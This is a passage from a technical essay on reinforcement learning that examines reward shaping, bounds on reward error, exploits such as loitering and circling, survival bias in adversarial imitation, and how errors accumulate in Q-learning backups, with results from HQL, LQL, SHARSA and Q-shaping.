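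Their remedy, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns $Q$ from the task reward and a separate value function, $\Phi$, from the advice. It picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$, subtracting $\Phi$ because it was learned from the negative of the advice. The weight $\xi$ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the advice influences only early behaviour. PIES found the shortest path despite bad advice, and good advice made it learn faster on a 20-by-20 grid and on balancing a pole. However, Behboudian and colleagues set the rate of decay according to the quality of the advice, so a designer who can't tell good advice from bad would have to guess the rate. In the four-square grid, the weight reached 0 after 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one.

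In harder tasks, the weight may fall too soon however it is set. Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. PIES did well at first, but its score dropped as the weight approached 0 halfway through training, and it never recovered. A potential-based conversion did even worse. It added the bonuses during the episode and subtracted them all on the last step. Because of discounting, a bonus from the first step must be multiplied by $1/\gamma^{N-1}$ when it is subtracted after $N$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, this factor can exceed $10^{19}$. The agent soon learned to stand still and never scored a point.

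Their own method changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions look best under the task reward. It outscored the other methods that come with a guarantee, and one version also outscored the unmodified bonus. But it ranks actions using learned value estimates, so in practice its protection depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### A reward error of δ per step

Most shaping terms in practice have no potential behind them. Suppose we know only that the shaped reward is never more than $\delta$ away from the intended one. For any policy,

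$$\big|\tilde J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\delta \;\le\; H\delta$$

so a return can be misstated by up to $H\delta$. Without a fixed end, $1/(1-\gamma)$ again takes the place of $H$.

Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the intended reward and $\tilde\pi$ the best policy for the shaped one. The shaped reward may understate $\pi^*$ by $H\delta$ and overstate $\tilde\pi$ by the same amount:

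$$J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \tilde J(\pi^*) + H\delta \;\le\; \tilde J(\tilde\pi) + H\delta \;\le\; J(\tilde\pi) + 2H\delta$$

The middle step holds because $\tilde\pi$ is optimal under the shaped reward. The trained agent can therefore lose up to $2H\delta$. If training doesn't reach the best shaped return, for example because of errors in learned values, the shortfall adds to this bound.

The loss can come close to this bound. Suppose an agent chooses between two roads of 100 steps, where each step is worth 0.55 points on the first road and 0.46 on the second. With $\delta = 0.05$, the shaped reward could be 0.50 per step on the first road and 0.51 on the second. The agent then takes the second road and loses 9 points, against a bound of 10.

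This growth is linear because a wrong reward at one step doesn't make the reward at the next step more wrong. In behaviour cloning, by contrast, a clone's first mistake can make all its later actions wrong.

The bound also improves if we know more about the shaping term. If $F$ is always between 0 and $\delta$, as with a pure bonus, it can't lower the return of $\pi^*$, so the loss is at most $H\delta$. If part of $F$ has the potential form, that part cancels, so we can subtract it before measuring $\delta$. The bound therefore depends on how far $F$ is from the nearest potential-based shaping term.

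### Loitering and circling

In the earlier example of the 20-square corridor, entering the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. The designer now adds a bonus of 0.05 for every step the agent spends standing in the last square, to encourage it to get there. With $k$ steps left, an agent in that square earns 1 point by entering the goal or $0.05k$ by standing still until the end, so standing still earns more when more than 20 steps remain. In an episode of 100 steps, an agent that makes no mistakes arrives with 81 steps left and can collect 4.05 points by staying there instead of entering the goal.

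This compares an agent that always enters the goal with one that never does. An agent that can observe the time step would do even better by waiting until the last step to enter.

The loss appears suddenly as the step limit increases. With a limit of 35 steps, the agent would have 16 left on arrival, and the bonus would do no harm. With a limit of 45, the agent doesn't enter the goal at all. The reward error grows steadily with the horizon, but it changes the agent's choice only when it exceeds the 1-point advantage of entering the goal. A designer who tests a shaped reward on short episodes could easily miss this.

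Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), when they trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it earned a reward for the half that led towards the goal and received no penalty for the other half.

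Klassen gives a simplified version with a row of four states. The agent loses 1 point for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so every round trip gains 1 point. Without a time limit or discounting, the agent can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per state, a step back loses 4 points and a round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping.

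Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recount another case from the 1999 paper, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

### Survival bias

A reward can favour the wrong policy when episodes vary in length, even if it makes no mistake about any particular action. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and the agent receives a reward for looking like the expert. A common reward is $-\ln(1 - D(s,a))$, where $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. This reward is never negative, so an agent can collect more of it by making the episode longer.

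Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes back once from the second state to the first before finishing, so it takes four steps instead of two. The backward step gets a reward of 0 because the expert never takes it. The step from the first state to the second makes up half of each agent's steps, so $D$ is 1/2 there. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other agent's, so $D$ is 2/3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the detour earns a total of 2.44 and the expert's route earns 1.78. Even when the discriminator is as accurate as it can be, the detour earns about 37% more than the behaviour the reward is meant to reproduce.

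The opposite choice, $\ln D(s,a)$, is never positive. It suits tasks that the agent should finish quickly, but in tasks where survival matters, the agent may end the episode early to avoid further penalties.

In one experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues used a discriminator that did not learn. It output 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the agent earned the same positive reward at each step whatever it did. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, this agent used no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed cloning. The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage because the researchers kept only every 20th step of the demonstrations, and they note that cloning is competitive when it gets the full recordings. Still, a good score for adversarial imitation on such a task may come partly from a built-in reward for staying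 upright.

The same bias was harmful on two simulated robot arm tasks where the aim was to finish quickly. With the always-positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely.

Müller and Kudenko note that adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the same as using the constant potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$, except at the end of an episode. There, the theorem about potentials requires the potential to jump to 0, which would give the agent a reward of $c/(1-\gamma)$, the value of all the later constants it will miss. For $c = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 5 points. Without this final reward, the constant gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

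Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves, and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert finishes early, its demonstrations contain this state, so the agent gets a reward for finishing. With this change, the agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks.

### Comparing 2Hδ with εH²

The bound for a shaped reward grows with $H$ and the older bound for cloning grows with $H^2$, which seems to favour reinforcement learning on long tasks. The table gives both bounds for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, with intended rewards between 0 and 1.

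| Bound on the lost return | $H=50$ | $H=100$ | $H=200$ | $H=400$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, $\varepsilon H^2$ | 2.5 | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Shaped reward, $2H\delta$ | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

The bounds are equal when $H = 2\delta/\varepsilon$, which is 100 here. Cloning has the better guarantee at shorter horizons, and the shaped reward does at longer ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bounds would instead be equal at 1,000 steps. If $\delta$ were 0.5, the second bound would be $H$, so it would not rule out the agent losing all the reward, whatever the horizon.

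How fast the loss grows with the horizon also varies. Foster and colleagues proved a linear bound for cloning when the policy class contains the expert and the policy uses the same decision rule at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that the loss can grow exponentially when actions are continuous. A shaped reward causes no loss if the shaping term is potential-based and training finds the best policy.

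A more basic difficulty is that $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are measured on different states. An engineer can estimate $\varepsilon$ from held-out demonstrations, because it is an average over the states the expert visits. A similar check would be almost useless for measuring the error from the loitering bonus. The expert never stands still in the last square, so the shaped reward is exactly right on the expert's states, and the error of 0.05 occurs only in behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations.

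The proof of the $2H\delta$ bound uses the reward error only in states reached by the best policy for the intended reward or by the policy that training produces. But nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce. To guarantee the bound, the error must therefore be at most $\delta$ everywhere the optimiser might lead the agent, which in a large task is nearly every state.

The optimiser also makes large errors more likely to matter. Suppose 1,000 policies each have a true return of 50, one more has a return of 55, and the shaped reward misstates each return by a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The most overstated of the 1,000 will appear to have a return of about 56.5, so an optimiser that picks the highest figure will usually miss the better policy. The more policies it can search, the larger the overstatement it is likely to find.

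A clone has no such incentive, though it can still drift into states where its training is useless. More demonstrations tend to reduce $\varepsilon$ if the policy class contains the expert, whereas more practice on a shaped reward leaves $\delta$ unchanged and may give the agent time to discover the loophole. In this sense reward error is a bias in the training target, as the claim about cloning supposes, and the quadratic bound for cloning doesn't measure that kind of error.

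### An unchanged optimum can still change learning

A potential-based term adds no such bias to the final ranking of policies, but it can slow training. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one with $\Phi$ added to its initial Q-values. A poorly chosen $\Phi$ therefore has the same effect as poor initial Q-values, which can take a long time to correct.

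Shaping can fail even when $\Phi$ is the optimal value function, if the initial Q-values don't suit it. With this $\Phi$, the best action in each state has a shaped reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one. Müller and Kudenko tried this in a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at $-1$, any bad action the agent tried looked better than the untried ones, so the agent kept repeating it. When they started at 1, the agent had to try every action. It didn't settle on a good route within 100,000 steps in either case, whereas an agent with initial values of 0 learned quickly.

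They also show that discounting can make the reward for a small improvement negative. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 10, the agent has to raise the potential by more than about 0.1 in one step to get a positive reward. Adding a constant to the potential can correct this on ordinary steps, but it also changes the reward for the last step and may make every ending look good or every ending look bad.

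Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured effects like these in two simulated navigation tasks. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The way was blocked by a wall in one task and by a line of lava in the other, each with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal gave a reward of between 0.1 and 1 point, depending on speed. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 block of squares in front of it. It learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for 3 million steps. Only the reward changed between conditions, and they registered their main comparisons in advance.

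They used two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest path around walls and lava. A third reward, like the bicycle's, gave a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance but no penalty for increasing it. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, from 10 runs per entry.

| Reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
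|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| One-sided bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

The size of a shaping term is a poor guide to its effect. None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned the task, and nearly every test episode ended in a loop. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever is worth about 2 points after discounting, which is more than the maximum reward for reaching the goal. Yet this bonus never exceeded 0.118 per step. The straight-line potential did no such damage, even though it gave about 0.5 for a single step into the lava from halfway.

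On the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both views. The evidence that it also beat the task reward alone was borderline with the larger view ($p = 0.0499$) and stronger with the smaller one ($p = 0.007$). Without shaping, most failed attempts ran out of time before the agent had crossed the lava line, so its main problem was finding the opening. The shortest-path potential leads the agent to the opening using a map that the agent can't see, which makes the comparison with the unshaped agent somewhat uneven.

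Both potentials made the agent die more often early in training. With the larger view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in the lava without shaping, compared with 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. The potentials were negative everywhere except where an episode ended, so stepping into the lava raised them to 0 and gave the agent an immediate reward. Halfway along the route, the straight-line potential gave 0.5 for that step and 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Shaping adds the same total over a whole episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has only begun to learn responds to the immediate reward.

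The most puzzling failures came from the wall task with the smaller view, where every unshaped run learned but 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never did. Those three agents moved in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a small reward that discounting creates. With a negative potential, standing still earns $(\gamma - 1)\Phi$, which is positive, and a failed episode had a higher undiscounted total reward than a successful one. They tested this by adding 1 to the potential, so that standing still was penalised. Two of 10 new runs still never learned, so this reward can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the small view may make the shaped values hard to learn, or that the program's rescaling of rewards may be the cause, but they tested neither. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also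 treats reward rescaling as one of the features of modern training under which the guarantee holds only conditionally.

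## How do errors in a learned Q-function add up?

Even if the training reward is exactly the intended one, so that the reward error $\delta$ is 0, TD learning can give the agent wrong targets, because each target contains one of the program's own learned estimates. In the corridor, an estimate for square 41 that was 4 points too low made the target for square 40 too low by the same amount. If training fits that target exactly, the target for square 39 is also 4 points too low. Any imperfection in the fit adds to the error at each step back.

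### The value error is a sum of residuals

Xu and colleagues derive an exact formula for the total error. Consider a task without randomness and a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, so that the policy follows a single chain of states to the end of the episode. Let $\gamma$ be 1, and let $u_t = \hat Q_t - Q^\pi_t$ be the value error at step $t$, where $\hat Q_t$ and $Q^\pi_t$ are the estimated and true Q-values.

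The true values satisfy $Q^\pi_t = r_t + Q^\pi_{t+1}$, so the reward $r_t$ equals $Q^\pi_t - Q^\pi_{t+1}$. Putting this into the Bellman residual gives

$$e_t = \hat Q_t - r_t - \hat Q_{t+1} = u_t - u_{t+1}$$

Each residual is the difference between two neighbouring value errors. When we add up the residuals from step $t$ onwards, the value errors in between cancel, just as the potentials did in potential-based shaping. No reward remains after the last step, so the program can set the value there to exactly 0, and $u_H = 0$. That leaves

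$$u_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} e_\tau$$

This is true of any set of estimates, at any point in training. The size of the sum depends mostly on the signs of the residuals. Suppose an episode has $H = 400$ steps and every residual has a size of 0.1. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, most of the residuals cancel, and the typical error at the start is $0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$. If the signs are all the same, the error is $0.1 \times 400 = 40$. The TD loss, which is the average squared residual, is 0.01 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart. In an episode of 1,600 steps, the two errors would be 4 and 160.

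Residuals can share a sign when training pulls all the estimates towards zero, as regularisation may do. If an agent loses 1 point at each of 400 steps, and every estimate ends up 0.1% closer to zero than its target, the estimate at the start is about −330 instead of −400.

If a program stores a separate number for each state-action pair on this chain and trains until those numbers stop changing, it has no residuals and no value error. In practice, residuals remain because a neural network can't fit every value exactly, training stops early, and the targets usually come from an older copy of the network, called the target network.

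Discounting limits the accumulation because it multiplies a residual $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the errors of 2 and 40 fall to about 1 and 17, and the larger error can't exceed 20 however long the episode is. But a reward 1,000 steps away also counts for less than 1% of its value, so the agent has little reason to pursue it.

### A small residual can hide a large error

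*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of the Bellman residual is only weakly related to the value error, even when the residual is measured on every state-action pair. One cause is that the error in an estimate can cancel with the error in its target. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and every estimate is 10 points too high, each residual is only $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$.

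They also proved that, with finite data, infinitely many wrong value functions can have residuals of zero. Suppose a log of the 100-square corridor lacks the step from square 50 to square 51. The estimates for squares 0 to 50 can then all be 30 points too high while every residual in the data is zero. The formula still holds because the missing step has a residual of 30, but training never measures it.

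Large errors occur in practice. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk through a giant maze that takes thousands of steps to solve. The reward was −1 or 0 at every step, so no true value could be positive. Yet in 14 of 15 runs with one-step TD learning, the average estimate rose above zero, and some averages passed 900. None of these agents solved any of the five maze tasks. Such errors don't behave like random noise, partly because the maximum in the Q-learning target tends to select actions whose estimated values are too high.

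### One-step and 64-step learning on the combination lock

Park and colleagues tested whether the length of the chain causes the error by comparing two versions of DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, on the combination lock. One version used one-step backups and the other used 64-step backups. The locks had between 256 and 4,096 states, with no discount. In the 4,096-state lock, a value has to pass through 4,096 estimates to get from the goal to the start with one-step backups, but only 64 with 64-step backups.

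The recordings covered all states and both actions evenly, and each 64-step segment continued with correct actions, so both versions had to learn the same Q-function. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers tried each version on single steps and on 64-step segments, and kept its better result.

One-step learning deteriorated faster than 64-step learning as the lock got longer. The two had similar TD errors, but one-step learning had much larger value errors, which increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target-network updates helped little or not at all.

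This is good evidence that fewer links mean smaller errors. It is less clear how much of the error was lasting bias and how much was unfinished learning, since a one-step update moves information back by only one state. On a similar lock, Xu and colleagues found that after a million updates, the error of one-step learning was about a thousand times larger with 4,096 states than with 512. Same-sign residuals of a constant size would make the error only eight times larger. The residuals must therefore have grown too, perhaps because a million updates were not enough for the longer lock.

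### The cost of a longer backup

The 64-step version benefited from recordings in which every action after the first was correct, which is rare in real data. An $n$-step target includes the rewards from the recorded agent's later actions. If those actions were poor, the target is too low even for a good first action.

In the 100-square corridor with open side rooms, the recorded agent might go through the correct doors in squares 40 to 42, then take the wrong door in square 43 and have to step back. After 10 steps, it would have earned 8 points and be in square 48 with 50 steps left. The 10-step target for the correct door in square 40 would be $8 + 50 = 58$, although the true value is 60. A one-step target would be $1 + 59 = 60$ if the estimate for square 41 were accurate.

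Xu and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in one approximate formula. Let $L_n$ be the average squared residual with $n$-step targets, and let $b$ be the return that an average recorded action loses compared with the policy whose value the program wants to learn. The squared error at the start of the episode is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_0^2] \;\approx\; \frac{H}{n}\,L_n \;+\; \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 H^2 b^2$$

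The first term falls as $n$ increases because the chain has $H/n$ links. The second term rises because the targets include more of the recorded actions. The second term is zero for one-step backups, which use only the action under evaluation. The table gives the typical error, the square root of this sum, for $H = 400$ and $L_n = 0.01$, if each mistake in the recording loses 2 points.

| Steps per backup | No mistakes in the recording | 1 mistake per 1,000 steps | 1 mistake per 100 steps |
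|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 7.9 |

Long backups are best for a nearly perfect recording, and one-step backups are best for a recording with one mistake in every 100 steps. Backups of intermediate length don't help much in the last column, because most of the bias is already present at 4 steps. But these figures assume that the residuals are random. If they all had the same sign, one-step learning would have an error of 40, and 4-step backups would reduce that part of the error to 10 but add about 6 points of bias.

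The formula also assumes that the task has no randomness. In a random environment, a longer backup includes more chance events, so its targets vary more. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) treats such unreliable targets as a separate problem.

Abraham and colleagues found the trade-off in the giant maze, where the recordings came from an exploring agent. The success rate was 0% with 1-step backups, 38.4% with 4-step backups and 6.1% with 64-step backups.

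The LQL method avoids much of the bias by using an inequality. The best possible return from a state can't be lower than the expected return from following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. LQL uses one-step targets and adds a penalty if the estimates violate this rule. In the corridor example, the penalty would push an estimate of 55 for square 40 up towards 58, but the recorded mistake would not pull down an estimate of 60. Other penalties push later estimates down when they imply too high a return for an earlier state. With 64-step segments, LQL succeeded in 75.7% of attempts in the giant maze. In random environments it has a bias of its own, because a lucky recording can make an action look better than it is, but it did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level tested.

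### Extending a target only through good actions

Xu and colleagues instead choose the length of each backup separately. Their method, Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), works backwards through a recorded segment and computes the targets

$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, c_{t+1}\big[\,Y_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\big]$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated value of the policy the program is learning. The gate $c_{t+1}$ is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the last term disappears and $Y_t$ is an ordinary one-step target. If it is 1, the target continues through the next recorded action.

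The program sets the gate by sampling $N$ actions from a behaviour-cloned policy. The gate is 1 if the recorded action's estimated value is at least as high as that of the best sample. In the corridor, the backup from square 40 would continue through the correct doors in squares 41 and 42 and stop before the wrong door in square 43. The target would be the 3 observed points plus the estimate of 57 for square 43, which gives the correct value of 60.

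Older corrections such as Retrace weight each recorded action by the ratio $\pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy to evaluate and $\mu$ is the policy that recorded the actions. Many modern policies generate actions without giving their probabilities, so a program can't compute this ratio directly. Xu and colleagues consider a policy $\pi$ proportional to $\mu\, e^{\tau Q}$, which favours actions with high Q-values. With this choice, $\mu$ cancels from the ratio. As $\tau$ increases, the largest weight that leaves the correct Q-function unchanged becomes the comparison of values in the gate. This argument assumes a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

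On the combination lock, some of the recorded actions were replaced with wrong ones, so that the share of 64-step segments without a mistake ranged from 25% to 100%. The 64-step method got much worse as soon as there were any mistakes. HQL had a smaller error than either fixed-length method at every horizon.

They also tested HQL on six groups of simulated robot tasks lasting 500 to 4,000 steps. The agents trained first on recordings, then by practising. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

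| Method | After the recordings | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Q-chunking, which evaluates 8 actions as one decision | 21 | 45 |
| LQL | 34 | 62 |
| HQL | 40 | 74 |
| HQL with action chunks | 41 | 81 |

The best fixed-length method, which used 8-step backups, reached 49% after practice. HQL without its gate used the same segments but had the lowest average of all the TD methods, so longer segments alone can't explain the improvement. With its gate, HQL used one step for 77% of its targets and two for 17%, and it never used more than six of the 16 available. Choosing which targets to extend seems to have mattered more than extending them far.

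On a second set of eight tasks of up to 5,000 steps, HQL with chunks averaged 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step backups and 46% for 200-step backups. The 200-step backups did worse than the 100-step ones on seven of the eight tasks, as the formula would predict for imperfect recordings. These figures come from only one training run per task.

The gate relies on the estimates it is supposed to improve, so if they rank a poor action above the alternatives, the backup continues through it. Comparing each action with more sampled actions makes the gate stricter, but it also makes the gate reject more good actions and brings HQL closer to one-step learning. Average success fell from 60% to 46% when Xu and colleagues increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, though the increase also changed how the agent chose its actions.

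### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues tested whether more data would fix these errors on their four robot tasks, using data sets up to about 1,000 times the usual size. The tasks were moving eight cubes, solving two button puzzles and guiding a humanoid through the giant maze. The data came from scripts that moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places, and the agents had to use it to reach specific goals.

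The standard reinforcement-learning methods often stopped improving well below full success. They generally did well on easier versions of the tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the scripts produced useful data. Using networks with up to 591 million parameters, transformers, larger batches or training for five times as long didn't solve the problem. But replacing one-step backups with $n$-step ones greatly improved performance on many of the tasks, even with the original network size.

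These results are the main evidence for the contrast Park and colleagues draw between Q-learning and next-token prediction, where an error in one prediction doesn't enter the target for another. The post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* adds that some successful methods also train on estimates, such as BYOL, which learns to represent images, but that their biases don't accumulate over a horizon. This explanation fits the results in the humanoid maze, where a reinforcement-learning method without TD learning did much better than the TD methods.

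But cloning also has recorded targets, and it failed completely on the eight-cube task. The clone took a goal as input and learned to copy the recorded actions that had led to it. Park and colleagues think a long horizon makes this harder because the right action depends on the state and a distant goal in increasingly complicated ways. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theory, in which the bound for cloning grows with the complexity of the policy. The scripts weren't trying to reach the test goals, so the test doesn't show what cloning could do with a billion steps from an expert at the task.

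Dividing the task into subgoals helped even without reinforcement learning. In behaviour cloning with subgoals, one policy predicts a state some steps ahead, and another copies the actions that lead to it. This method did much better than ordinary cloning on some tasks, and on the eight-cube task it was hard to get any success without subgoals.

SHARSA, Park and colleagues' own method, combines subgoals with longer backups:

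1. A cloned high-level policy proposes several subgoals, each a state that might follow $n$ steps later.
2. A value function picks the best one. It learns from $n$ observed rewards and the estimated value of the recorded behaviour afterwards, so it needs far fewer links than one-step TD learning.
3. A cloned low-level policy chooses actions that lead to that subgoal.

A variant called double SHARSA also uses a value function to choose among low-level actions. SHARSA and this variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all. Like long backups, SHARSA relies on the recorded behaviour being close to optimal over short stretches. Using two levels shortens the chain but doesn't remove it, so the problem could return on a long enough task.

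### Shaping the Q-function directly

A designer can start the Q-function closer to the right values instead of changing the backups. Wiewiora proved that this can be equivalent to potential-based shaping by comparing two Q-learners with the same learning rate $\alpha$. The first starts from $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the task reward plus the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The second starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives only the task reward.

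Suppose that, before some update, the second learner's values still equal the first learner's values $Q$ plus the potential. The second learner then changes its value by $\alpha$ times

$$r + \gamma\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

The first learner's value changes by $\alpha$ times the same expression, though its potentials come from the shaping reward. Both values therefore change by the same amount, so the initial difference of $\Phi(s)$ between them stays the same throughout training.

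The difference is also the same for every action in a state, so the learners behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values, as the usual exploration rules do. The proof assumes that they have had the same experiences and store each value separately. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict". With a neural network, fitting the initial output to $\Phi$ also affects how the network later generalises, so the two methods can behave differently. Wiewiora thought that shaping might still have advantages in continuous state spaces.

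Learning speed depends on how the initial values compare with the potential. In the grid where the potential was the optimal value function, initial values of 0 worked well, but Müller and Kudenko conclude that values just below 0 would be ideal. The value of a bad action then falls below those of the untried actions, so the agent tries something else, while the value of the best action rises above them, so the agent keeps choosing it.

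### Q-shaping with a language model

A potential raises or lowers the values of all actions in a state together. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) describes a method that gives advice about individual actions. The language model GPT-4o reads a task description and writes code that assigns positive Q-values to promising actions and negative ones to unhelpful actions. For a robot that has to open a drawer in front of it, moving the arm backwards might get a negative value.

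The program starts 20 agents that use TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. After 5,000 steps of exploration, it trains each Q-network on the suggested values and moves the policy towards the good actions and away from the bad ones. After another 10,000 steps, it removes the weaker half of the agents and continues ordinary training with the rest.

Wu tested Q-shaping on 20 simulated control tasks and measured how quickly the agents reached 80% of the best baseline performance. By this measure, Q-shaping improved on the best of four standard algorithms for each task by an average of 16.87%, and on TD3 by an average of 55.39%. Wu also compared it, on four robot-arm tasks, with two methods that use a language model to write a reward. Q-shaping's peak performance was on average 253.80% higher than that of the better method.

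The last figure probably overstates the advantage. One of the two methods, Eureka, normally revises its reward over several rounds, but Wu allowed only one because each round takes so long. Removing the weaker half of the agents also favours Q-shaping, though this was not the main reason for its success. Plain TD3 failed to reach the required level within a million steps on three of the same four tasks. TD3 with the suggested values reached that level on all four without removing any agents, in 30,000 to 860,000 steps. Removing the weaker agents reduced this to between 25,000 and 790,000 steps.

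Wu claims that the suggested values don't change the best policy the agent eventually learns. The argument is that Q-learning on a given set of transitions has a single final solution, whatever values it starts from. This depends on several conditions:

- **The advice has to stop.** With a learning rate of 0.1, adding 0.01 to a Q-value at every update would have the same effect as a permanent reward bonus of 0.1. Wu's program applies the suggestions only at an early stage.
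- **The data have to be the same.** The theorem concerns the best policy for the transitions in the agent's memory. Q-shaping is meant to change which transitions the agent collects, so bad advice could still leave it without the ones it needs.
- **Training has to converge.** Exact updates of a table bring the values closer to the solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. The experiments used neural networks, for which this guarantee doesn't hold in general.

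### When does a wrong initial value wash out?

*Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, under standard conditions, when Q-values are stored in a table and the policy is fixed, the error from a wrong initial value shrinks geometrically on all state-action pairs the policy can reach. If each sweep applies an exact one-step update to every pair, it multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an initial error of 50 falls to about 0.3 or less after 500 sweeps.

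Without a discount, the correction has to travel back from the end of the episode. Suppose all the estimates in a 400-square corridor start 50 points too high, and each sweep updates every square once from the previous sweep's values. The first sweep corrects only the last square, because every other square has the same error as its neighbour and so has no residual. After 100 sweeps, the first 300 squares are still 50 points too high. With 64-step backups along a correct recording, seven sweeps would correct the whole corridor.

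A wrong value can last indefinitely if the agent never tries the action. Suppose that in square 40 of the 100-square corridor with open side rooms, the correct door is worth 60 but its estimate starts at 50, and the agent has learned that the wrong door is worth 58. An agent that always picks the higher estimate will take the wrong door every time and never correct the error. Occasional random actions would correct it eventually. If the estimate started at 70, the agent would try the correct door and the estimate would come down to 60.

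This is why values that start too high are usually safer for an agent that can explore. Wiewiora notes that with values below the optimum, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In an environment without randomness, optimistic values keep that growth polynomial. An agent that learns only from a fixed recording can't try the actions it overestimates, so an overestimate for an action missing from the recording may remain however long the agent trains.

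## Does looking further ahead on a shaped reward add bias or remove it?

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) prove in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* that looking more steps ahead improves the performance guarantee when the shaping potential is an imperfect estimate of the optimal value function. An agent that optimises one shaped step at a time can do very badly in this setting. This is nearly the opposite of the argument for cloning's one-step targets, which is that errors add up over the steps of a longer target.

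They call the supplied estimate an oracle. With $\hat V$ for the oracle and $V^*$ for the optimal value function, the shaped reward is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

If the oracle is exact, as in Müller and Kudenko's grid, the shaped reward alone is enough to identify the best action. In the 100-square corridor with open side rooms, where $\gamma$ is 1, the correct door in square 40 at step 40 gives $1 + 59 - 60 = 0$ and the wrong door gives $0 + 58 - 60 = -2$. The −2 is the total reward lost over the long term by taking the detour.

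### AggreVaTe

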